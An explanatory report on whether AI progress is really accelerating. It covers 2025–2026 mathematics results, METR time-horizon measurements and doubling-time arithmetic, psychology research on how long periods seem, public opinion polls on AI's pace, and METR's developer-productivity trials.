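# Perceived acceleration of technological change in AI, and its effects on forecasting and policy

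## What it means to say that AI is speeding up

People who follow artificial intelligence often say that a few months in the field feel like years, and that evidence two or three years old no longer describes the technology. This matters to forecasters, who project AI's future from its past, and to legislators, who rely on published studies when they write rules. Both groups should discount old evidence heavily if the impression is right, but if it is partly an illusion, doing so would lead them to throw away good data and read too much into the last few months. In one well-documented case from mathematics, a reasonable belief about AI became wrong within about a year, between late 2025 and late 2026.

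In a late 2025 Live Science article, *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London compared AI in mathematics to chess computers in the decades before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He argued that AI systems were doing things humans already knew how to do, and that mathematicians had not yet learned anything interesting from them.

Buzzard had good grounds. Google's Gemini Deep Think had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that is a contest for high-school students. A Meta model had made headlines with an "impossible" problem about the stability of moving systems, but it solved 10.1% of randomly generated cases, against 2.1% for earlier algorithms, and needed a lot of human help. Other close observers still held similar views in early 2026. In January, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto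 put the models at "about the level of a contest problem". *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls that remark obsolete by May. In February, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea.

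In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

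Buzzard had also set a narrower test, a proof of a theorem "that no human can prove", and the Riemann proof may not meet it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The broader belief that AI had told mathematicians nothing new was proved wrong in well under a year. Even people who expected rapid progress got the timing wrong. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told Live Science that AI might soon settle conjectures by the thousand, yet later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of Riemann might come in 2050.

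Striking results in mathematics do not show how quickly beliefs about AI go out of date in general, because mathematics is only one field. They also do not show whether AI progress sped up, which depends on what "speeding up" means.

### Three meanings of one remark

Someone who says that the last year in AI felt like five may be describing how slowly the time seemed to pass, or how long it seems in memory. The same words can mean that the year brought as many new models and results as several years used to. They can also mean that progress is accelerating, so that AI improved more quickly over the last year than over the year before.

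The claim that AI is speeding up can refer to how long a period feels, how much has changed, or whether the rate of change has increased. Any of these can occur without the others. A week of waiting for a medical result can feel endless even though nothing happens, and a field can change enormously every year without accelerating. Each also requires different evidence. People's own reports are the main evidence of how long a period felt to them. The amount of change depends on what one chooses to count, and showing acceleration requires measuring the rate of change in the same quantity over two different periods.

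Lance Ulanoff's mid-2025 TechRadar column, *We're all on AI time now*, shifts between all of these meanings. The phrase "AI time", and the remark that it leaves little time for self-reflection, describe how the period feels. Ulanoff then notes that ChatGPT took two years to reach 365 billion annual searches and Google took nine, a comparison that shows how much has changed in adoption rather than ability. Finally, the column presents a proposed law that model capabilities double every three months, whereas transistors on a chip double every two years.

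The column gives no measurement for its three-month figure. Even if the figure were right, a doubling time that stays at three months would mean a very fast but constant growth rate. The comparison with transistors also involves two different quantities. Ulanoff concedes that earlier shifts, such as the move to digital publishing, felt rapid too, although most of that change was gradual.

After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, claimed in November 2026 that the rate of AI progress had itself increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because METR gave a baseline period and an error range, other researchers can test the claim.

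### Speed and acceleration

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, *d*, is the time it takes to double. Over a period *t* it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

so a quantity that doubles every six months grows over two years by 2^(24/6), or 16 times. The table uses invented figures. The steady quantity doubles every six months throughout. The other one does the same until month 12 and then doubles every three months.

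| Month | Steady growth | Added in last six months | Doublings so far | Growth that speeds up | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 6 |

On a chart with a linear vertical axis, steady growth curves upward ever more steeply, because it adds 1, then 2, then 4, then 8. Viewers will naturally call this acceleration, which is true of the amounts added but not of the growth rate, since the quantity doubles every half-year. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same height, so steady growth appears as a straight line with slope 1/*d*, and only the quantity whose doubling time shortens bends upward.

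The growing amounts are real, and an employer who has to retrain staff for each new capability may care about them more than about *d*. A forecaster who extends a trend cares about *d*, because an error in it compounds. Setting *t* to twelve months converts a doubling time into yearly growth. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, and growing tenfold in a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts growth on one measure at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

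A single jump can look like acceleration too. If one unusually good model arrives and growth then continues at the old rate, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts upward but keeps its slope, whereas a higher growth rate makes the line steeper. With only a model or two after the change, nobody can tell the two apart. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, with no change in the growth rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule out that explanation.

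Steady progress can also suddenly overturn a belief about a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI models put probabilities on future events, and compares them with superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters still led, with an error score of 0.081 against the best model's 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The forecaster Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years.

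In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. That date falls within the range projected by the straight line, so acceleration isn't needed to explain it. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) withdrew its author's claim from a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but added that the claim was "probably true at the time".

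The parity result also relies on old human scores. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they come from a single round in 2024, and the institute itself says its extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. A live contest gives some independent support for parity. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with humans in third and fourth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

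### What the measurements measure

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models publicly available at a given date. The models that qualify change every few months, and the term excludes models that companies have built but not released. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. **Saturation** is the point at which models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this prevents researchers from plotting a long-term trend.

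METR measures AI progress by **time horizon**, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times expert programmers on software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish much sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

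The research group Epoch AI takes another route with the **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, a single scale of model capability that combines many benchmarks.

Whether AI seems to be accelerating can depend on the measure. When Mythos jumped ahead on METR's chart in spring 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that it was close to trend on the ECI, which covers more than software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that success half the time is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable work. Both points are fair, but neither shows that software progress had continued at its old pace.

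Saturation also makes the newest measurements in a series less reliable, and those are where people look for acceleration. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could not determine its limit. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

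### How much weight old evidence deserves

Forecasters and legislators therefore have to decide how much weight to give evidence according to its age. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, faced that decision in January 2026 and revisited it in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). The longest time horizon in January was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress seemed faster in recent models, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours. By early March that looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, and relied more on the model's ability to solve, at least sometimes, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

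Forecasts depend heavily on whether they use the long-run or the recent doubling time. In spring 2026 The Indian Express described METR's long-run doubling time as about seven months and the recent one as three to four. Starting from five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours after one year and 54 after two, while a four-month doubling time gives 40 and 320. If the process has changed, a forecast based on the long trend will fall further behind every month. But a short run of recent points is noisy, and a forecast based on it may project a burst that has already ended.

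Forecasters of mathematics faced a similar choice, but with a much longer history. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, had to estimate the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland estimates that such problems have stood for about a century on average, and notes that mathematicians had solved only one since the prize began in 2000. He weighed this against a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland's forecast was 40%, while the median expert and the median superforecaster on the institute's panel both gave about 20%. The question is still formally open, because the prize rules require two years to pass after publication.

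Newer evidence can also be less reliable. METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. A new experiment, from August 2025, used more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls its results an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Lower pay also changed who signed up, and METR could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The Indian Express reported the follow-up more firmly, as a probable speedup of about 20%. A legislator who wants to know how AI affects programmers' productivity must therefore choose between the more reliable trial and the one that tested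 newer tools.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to that choice. Psychologists have run experiments on how long a period seems to last, and pollsters have surveyed people on how fast they think the world is changing. Historical series can be used to compare the present with earlier periods when people said that other technologies were speeding up. Capability measurements provide direct evidence about acceleration, and audits of published studies show how old the tested models are by the time readers see the results. Statistical theory and experiments on judgement cover forecasting when a trend may have changed, including anchoring, the habit of adjusting too little from a starting number. Past forecasts of AI have now been scored, and there is a record of how legislatures and regulators wrote rules for technologies that kept changing.

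## Experiments on how long a period seems to last

Psychologists ask separately about how long a period lasted and how fast it went by. A **retrospective duration judgement** is a person's estimate, made afterwards, of the period's length, as when someone says that six months in AI felt like three years. A **passage-of-time judgement** is a person's assessment of its speed, as when someone says that the same six months flew by. Kosak and Hilbert point out in *The Passage of Years* (2021) that the two judgements often conflict for the same interval.

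How long an interval seems also depends on whether people know in advance that they will have to judge it. In prospective timing they do, and the usual model is an internal clock in which the brain gives off pulses, working memory collects them, and the person compares the total with a remembered standard. A demanding task leaves less attention for time, so the interval seems shorter. In retrospective timing the question comes as a surprise, so people have to reconstruct the interval from what they remember, as Liubertas explains in *Beyond lifespan and healthspan* (2026). An eventful interval then tends to seem longer. A busy afternoon can therefore seem short while it lasts but long when remembered the next day.

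| Question | What it asks about | What the answer mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Say when you think ten minutes have passed | Length, during the interval | Attention to time |
| How fast is this week going? | Speed, during the interval | Attention, mood, hurry |
| How long ago does ChatGPT's release seem? | Length, afterwards | Memory |
| How fast did the past year go? | Speed, afterwards | Disputed |

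Most research on whole years uses the question in the last row.

### The memory account

In 1890 William James gave the classic explanation of why years seem shorter as people age. He argued that young people constantly have new experiences and remember them in detail, while adults turn more of life into routine, until the years "grow hollow and collapse". In 1969 Robert Ornstein developed this idea into a theory that an interval seems longer afterwards the more information a person has stored from it. Later experiments by Richard Block gave evidence against this simple version, because people who processed material more deeply stored more of it but did not necessarily give longer estimates. In 1978 Block and a colleague proposed the contextual-change hypothesis, which says that the estimate depends on how much change a person remembers in what they were doing, thinking or feeling.

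The account fits experiments on periods of minutes fairly well. *Reminiscing and the Passage of Years* (Kosak and Kuhbandner, 2021) describes one in which a film seemed to have lasted longer than a wait in an empty room. The account also has some support over periods of days. Holidaymakers judged the last part of a short holiday to have been shorter than the earlier parts, and members of a kibbutz said that time passed faster in their regular job than in an unfamiliar one. Kosak and Hilbert object that both studies told people which days or jobs to compare, which may itself have prompted them to search their memories.

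Researchers who extended the memory account to periods of years also assumed that a period that seems long must seem to have passed slowly. They then tested the account almost entirely by asking people how fast time seemed to have passed. When such a test fails, the assumption may be wrong, and the memory account could still be right about how long a period seems.

### Age and the past decade

Much of this research began as an attempt to explain why life seems to speed up with age. In *Age effects in perception of time*, Wittmann and Lehnhoff (2005) surveyed 499 people aged 14 to 94. Older people reported that time passed faster, but age accounted for at most 10% of the variation in answers. Wittmann and Lehnhoff suggested that older people had fewer new activities and life events to look back on, though they had not counted anyone's events or memories.

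Friedman and Janssen (2010), in *Aging and the speed of time*, tested seven explanations for why time seems to speed up with age on 1,865 adults in two countries. They began with 49 New Zealand students and 50 older adults, as Jarrett reported in *Doubt cast on the maxim that time goes faster as you get older* (2010). In the larger survey that followed, age explained 1.4% of the variation in overall speed ratings and 4.5% for the past ten years. Janssen, Naka and Friedman (2013), in *Why does life appear to speed up as people get older?*, asked 868 people in Japan the same questions. Age explained 3.2% of the variation for the past decade and made no detectable difference for the past week, month or year.

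People of all ages feel that time goes fast. In the Japanese survey, 73% of answers were "fast" or "very fast", and only 5% were "slow" or "very slow". A researcher's age therefore poorly explains the feeling that the past year in AI flew by. Winkler, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Has it really Been that Long?* (2017) that the age effect appears only when people have something to compare with, such as an earlier period of their own lives. Remarks about the pace of AI usually contain such a comparison.

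### Counting events and memories

If memories determine how fast a period seems to have gone, people with more memories of it should rate it as having passed more slowly. Wittmann, Rudolph and colleagues noted in *Time Perspective and Emotion Regulation as Predictors of Age-Related Subjective Passage of Time* (2015) that this intuitive idea still lacked proof. Kosak and Hilbert tested it by asking people how fast the past five years had gone. They wanted to know whether people consult their memories without noticing, which psychologists call covert retrieval, so they always asked for the speed rating before mentioning any events.

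In a paper questionnaire, 293 people, most of them trainee teachers, rated how fast the five years had passed, from 1 (very slow) to 7 (very fast). They then ticked which of 26 life events they had experienced, such as a marriage, a bereavement or the loss of a job. On average, they rated the period 5.6 and ticked about eight events. An online version with 263 people covered a wider range of ages. Another 262 people recalled as many personally important memories as came to mind, seven on average.

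The number of events or memories did not predict the speed rating in any of the three samples. Each sample was large enough to give a better than 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is about the size of the effect of age on speed ratings for the past decade. A weaker link could have gone undetected, and a list of major life events leaves out the small novelties that James had in mind.

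Teghil, Wittmann and colleagues (2026), in *Memory encoding for new information, not autobiographical memory load*, addressed the original question more directly. They recruited 120 Italian and German speakers, 20 in each age group from the twenties to the seventies and over. Participants rated how quickly the past ten years and the past year had seemed to pass, then had 90 seconds per period to name as many specific events as they could. They also took a cognitive test that included repeating six words a few minutes after learning them.

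Older people rated the decade as faster (a correlation of 0.26) and named fewer events, but the number of events a person named was almost unrelated to how fast the decade seemed (−0.09). People who remembered fewer of the six words after a delay reported a faster decade (−0.29). Teghil and colleagues suggest that the feeling depends on how much new information a person takes in over the years, rather than on how many personal memories they recall when asked.

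That would preserve part of the memory account, but the evidence is weak. Six words on one afternoon measure ten years of learning only indirectly. The age effect also depended on participants in their twenties, whose past decade included school and adolescence. Without them, the correlation with age fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

Other results conflict with the memory account. In *The time of your life*, Landau and Ryu (2026) review four studies from 2024 that they carried out with colleagues on how people remember a past summer or year. In three of the four, people who said that more events stood out judged the period to have passed faster. So did people who felt they had grown more as a person. Landau and Ryu suggest that these judgments depend on how people picture time. Someone who imagines a year as a container will find a full one large, and therefore slow, while someone who imagines it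 as a road will notice how many milestones have gone by and conclude that the journey was quick.

For periods of years, the account's best support comes from experiments that manipulate memory. In three 2018 studies by Landau and other colleagues, people who grouped the events of their past year into broad categories judged that the year had passed faster than people who did not. In a 2019 experiment, Kosak, Kuhbandner and Hilbert asked people to recall events from the past five years before rating how fast those years had passed. Those who recalled many events rated the years as passing more slowly than people who had recalled nothing, and those who recalled only a few rated them as passing faster.

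These findings are compatible with the failed correlations if memories affect the rating only when something has brought them to mind. Whether the memories are happy seems to matter little. Kosak and Kuhbandner had 282 people recall five positive or five negative events, and the average ratings were 5.41 and 5.25 respectively, too close to show a difference between the groups.

### Time pressure and other explanations

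Time pressure is the sense of having too much to do in too little time. In Friedman and Janssen's larger survey, it explained 10% of the variation in overall speed ratings, about seven times as much as age did. Janssen and colleagues found that it explained 7.8% in Japan. There, people who felt rushed now said the past week, month and year had gone quickly, while people who remembered being rushed ten years earlier said the same of the past decade. These are correlations, and feeling that time is flying may itself make people feel rushed.

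Janssen and colleagues also found evidence that people forget how rushed they used to be. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated their current time pressure at 0.91 on average and their time pressure ten years earlier at 0.23. Older participants reported less current pressure than younger ones, though they should have reported more if pressure really rose through life. Participants aged 16 to 20 rated their current pressure at 1.23, whereas those aged 26 to 30 rated their pressure ten years earlier at −0.33. These are different people, so part of the gap could be real if teenagers had become busier over the decade. But similar gaps appeared across most of adulthood, which makes forgetting a plausible cause.

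The attention account is based on the observation that time seems to pass slowly for someone watching a clock and quickly for someone absorbed in a task. *An indicator of the view of time passing*, a paper on a questionnaire for Chinese students, cites earlier findings that absorbing activities make time seem to pass faster for young people but not for old people. Attention may explain why an afternoon seems short, but it is less likely to explain why a year does, because hardly anyone stays absorbed for that long.

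A deadline can reverse the effect of attention to time. Ogden, Alatrany and colleagues (2024), in *Distortions to the passage of time for annual events*, asked 789 people in the UK whether Christmas comes around more quickly each year, and 621 people in Iraq the same about Ramadan. Agreement was 76% in the UK and 70% in Iraq. People who thought more about time from day to day agreed more strongly. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this thinking multiplied the odds of a higher level of agreement by 1.58 in the UK and 1.37 in Iraq. People who enjoyed the event more also agreed more strongly.

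People who often forgot things they had meant to do were slightly more likely to agree, but forgetting past events made no difference after controlling for the other factors. Ogden and colleagues take the first link as a sign of time pressure, since both festivals need a lot of preparation. These results are only indirect evidence against the memory account, because the questionnaire measured everyday lapses and not how much people remembered of the year. Older people were no more likely to agree in the UK, and were less likely to in Iraq. Together, the factors explained only a small part of the differences between people.

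According to the memory account, repetitive days leave few separate memories and so seem to have gone quickly. Winkler and colleagues found that people with more routine in their lives reported that time passed faster. Friedman and Janssen found no such link, and it appeared in only two of the four studies that Landau and Ryu review.

Finally, people who report that time passes quickly may be repeating a common saying. In a 2019 study by Lee and Janssen, participants who already knew the saying that life speeds up with age were more likely to report that their own time passed quickly. Landau and Ryu add that being busy carries prestige, so people may say that the year flew by partly to seem productive. Ogden and colleagues concede that their question may have measured agreement with a cliché. The cliché predates modern technology, since Virgil and Seneca both wrote about time slipping away.

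### What the accounts imply for a year of AI news

None of these experiments asked about AI or measured how much technology news people followed, so applying the accounts to AI is an inference. Landau and Ryu report that the idea that technological and social change makes life seem faster has rarely been tested directly, and they propose comparing groups with different exposure to such change. Surveys ask people how fast they think technology is changing, which is a different question from how fast their own time seemed to pass.

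The closest test is *Sociohistorical Change in Urban Older Adults' Perceived Speed of Time and Time Pressure* (Löckenhoff, Drewelies and colleagues, 2021), which compared 256 older Berliners interviewed in 1990–93 with 248 interviewed in 2009–14, matched by age and education. Both groups averaged 77 years old. Between the two sets of interviews, Berlin changed a great deal in the aftermath of German reunification, including a shift from traditional industries towards high-tech ones. The later group reported more time pressure but did not say that time passed faster. Two decades of change therefore had no visible effect on how fast time seemed to pass, at least among people who were mostly retired and avoided many of new technology's effects on working life. The measure was also coarse, since the answers came from three questions with three options each.

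The accounts make different predictions for a working person who follows AI closely, such as a mathematician looking back in December 2026. Between May and November, AI had produced a run of major results, from the disproof of the Erdős conjecture on distances to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Hindustan Times reported. On the memory account, May should seem a long time ago because so many distinct events lie in between. Landau and Ryu describe an experiment consistent with this, in which people who recalled more developments connected with an event judged that the event had happened longer ago.

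The same months probably also brought papers to read, lectures to rewrite and colleagues asking what it all meant. That time pressure would be expected to make the months seem to pass quickly. The mathematician can therefore truthfully say both that May seems like years ago and that the autumn went by very fast, because the first is a judgment of length based on memory and the second is a judgment of speed based on feeling rushed.

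Neither prediction holds for everyone. A casual reader who thinks of each announcement as "another new model" has grouped the year's events into a single category, as participants did in Landau's 2018 experiments, and might feel that the year passed quickly and remember little of it. Question order could also matter. By analogy with the 2019 recall experiment, someone who has just read a long list of the year's AI milestones might say that the year passed more slowly than someone asked without warning would. And in a field where people regularly talk about "AI time", some will agree that everything is speeding up because they have heard it so often.

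Forgetting past time pressure could also make AI progress seem to accelerate when it has not. Suppose someone working in AI felt equally rushed in 2023 and 2026. If their memory of the pressure in 2023 has faded, the present will seem more hectic, and they would naturally conclude that AI has sped up. They would reach that conclusion whether the doubling time of AI capabilities had stayed constant or shortened. To tell whether the pressure had grown or the memory had faded, a researcher would need ratings that the same people gave in both years.

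## Surveys and self-reports of the pace of change

Most large polls on the subject measure how many people think technology is changing too fast. The answers depend on both how fast people think it is changing and whether they welcome that pace, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that change seems faster to them.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. In the survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In May, The Economist and YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens how they felt about the pace of AI's advance, and 71% chose "too fast", 27% "the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". On a similar question three weeks later, the corresponding shares were 65%, 22%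 and 1%, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026).

People without an opinion probably account for most of the eight-point rise in the share saying "too fast" in the spring and the six-point fall that followed. The early May results contain no "not sure" answers, whereas about 12% of people in the poll at the start of June gave none of the three main answers. Among people who gave one of those answers, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in February, 71% in early May and 74% at the start of June. Roughly three-quarters of Americans with a view therefore think AI is moving too fast, with no clear trend over those four months.

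Majorities also said this about technology well before ChatGPT. Edelman's *Trust in Technology* (2020) reports an online survey in 28 countries and territories from October and November 2019, in which 61% said that technology was changing too fast. Edelman, a public relations firm, counted the top four points of a nine-point scale as "fast", so the 61% includes anyone who chose the point just above the middle. Foroohar (2015), in *How technology is making all of us less trusting*, had already summarized Edelman's survey of that year as showing that technology was moving too fast for the average person.

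The polling company Ipsos (2024) surveyed 50,237 adults in 50 countries and territories between February and April 2024, and more than eight in ten felt the world was moving too fast. Ipsos began this series in 2014 and lists the feeling among the "constants" of the past decade, but adds that AI and mass data have strengthened it. The format may inflate the figure, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, and some people tend to agree with any statement.

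These surveys can't be joined into one trend line because Edelman asked about technology in general, Ipsos about the world, and Pew about AI in one country, each with a different scale. If most people already said in 2019 that technology was changing too fast, a majority saying the same about AI in 2026 is poor evidence that change has sped up since.

### Speed without "too"

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of these, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The question did not ask whether the speed was a good thing, and a comparison with YouGov's May poll suggests how much that omission affects the answers. The breakdowns for "too fast" come from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development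 moving too fast* (2026).

| Group | AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | AI is moving faster than expected (Quinnipiac University) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 51% |
| Under 30 | 64% | 54% |
| 65 and over (YouGov); born 1946–1964 (Quinnipiac) | 79% | 54% |
| Democrats | 77% | 58% |
| Independents | 69% | 50% |
| Republicans | 68% | 51% |

Older people were 15 percentage points more likely than young adults to say AI was moving too fast, but baby boomers and young adults were equally likely to say it had outpaced their expectations. Among the oldest group, born before 1946, only 42% said it had, and 14% gave no answer. Young and old seem to have noticed a similar pace of change, but older people liked it less.

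Differences between the parties don't shrink in the same way. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give either answer, and more of them were "very concerned" about AI (49% against 28%). Women were more concerned than men and more often surprised by the pace. A single poll can't show whether being surprised makes people worry or worried people pay more attention to evidence of rapid change.

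Quinnipiac's wording also has a weakness, because it asks respondents to compare AI's progress with their own expectations. People who expect growth in equal steps will be repeatedly surprised by growth that compounds at a steady rate, so they may answer "faster than I expected" even if the growth rate has not increased.

Other pollsters have combined speed and disapproval in a single question. Lau (2024), in *Over half in S'pore say society, technology changing too fast*, reports that more than half of Edelman's Singapore respondents agreed that society and technology were changing too quickly and in ways that did not benefit them. Someone who finds the pace too fast but beneficial cannot answer such a question accurately.

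If "too fast" partly measures dislike, people's answers should depend partly on their attitudes to AI, and those attitudes have not followed the technology closely. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. By August 2023 it had reached 52%. It has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

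Answers to some other attitude questions did change in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that attitudes had become less positive after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Nearly four in ten now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Concern about jobs probably explains part of this shift. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Forecasters can't infer from these changes how fast AI itself was improving.

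### What AI researchers report

A 2016 survey by the research project AI Impacts came much closer to asking about acceleration. It asked AI researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that 67% said the second half and 10% the first.

However, the two halves of respondents' careers were short and covered different years for different people. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so a typical answer compared roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Deep learning took over the field in those years, and the answers may well be right about that period. But researchers also spend the first half of a short career learning the basics, and they may remember results from that time less vividly than last month's. Even a correct answer from 2016 can't show whether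 AI sped up again in 2024 or 2026.

AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace they would like, separately from how fast progress had been. In the 2023 wave (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), 2,778 researchers said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress than at the time, 27% the same speed and 38% faster progress. Only 1% or 2% of the public say AI is moving too slowly. Researchers and the public could therefore perceive the same speed and still disagree about whether it is too fast or too slow.

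Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* remarks that every other AI paper seems to open by saying that progress has been fast, but that few people specify how fast or whether anyone predicted it.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Self-reports about AI are hard to check, because hardly anyone times the same work with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known exception, a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

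Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they were assessing their own recent work on code they knew well. Their answers were retrospective duration judgements, which depend on memory. Waiting for an AI tool and checking its output may leave a weaker memory of effort than writing the same code by hand, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

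METR (2026) still cites this gap of about 40 percentage points as a reason to distrust survey answers about productivity. In its survey of AI use, published in May 2026, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had changed the value of their work than any other group studied. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier finding in mind. If so, they may be better judges of AI's effect, or they may have learned to answer cautiously.

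The measured slowdown is out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed developers up materially. In the February 2026 follow-up, Becker and colleagues estimated that developers from the first trial saved 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and that newly recruited developers saved 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so these estimates alone don't prove a speedup.

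The true effect was probably larger. Besides the developers who refused to take part, others held back tasks because they expected AI to make that work much faster, so the trial left out many of the tasks where AI helped most.

The 19% slowdown measures how AI tools from the first half of 2025 affected programmers, so it would be a mistake to cite it in December 2026 as the current effect of AI. It would also be a mistake to cite the follow-up as proof of an 18% speedup, since METR considers that design unreliable. The perception gap is less outdated because it is a finding about people, but its size also dates from early 2025. Developers have since had more than a year to learn where AI wastes their time, so they may no longer overestimate its effect on their speed by 40 points.

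### From a wall to a boom in eighteen months

Commentary on AI is also a form of self-report, and it changed direction several times between late 2024 and early 2026. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Reuters quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. Many writers concluded that AI progress had stalled.

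The reports of a slowdown were about pretraining, which is only one way of improving models. Some people repeated them as reports that AI itself was slowing, and they were wrong within weeks. In December OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released to the public, which was still a large improvement.

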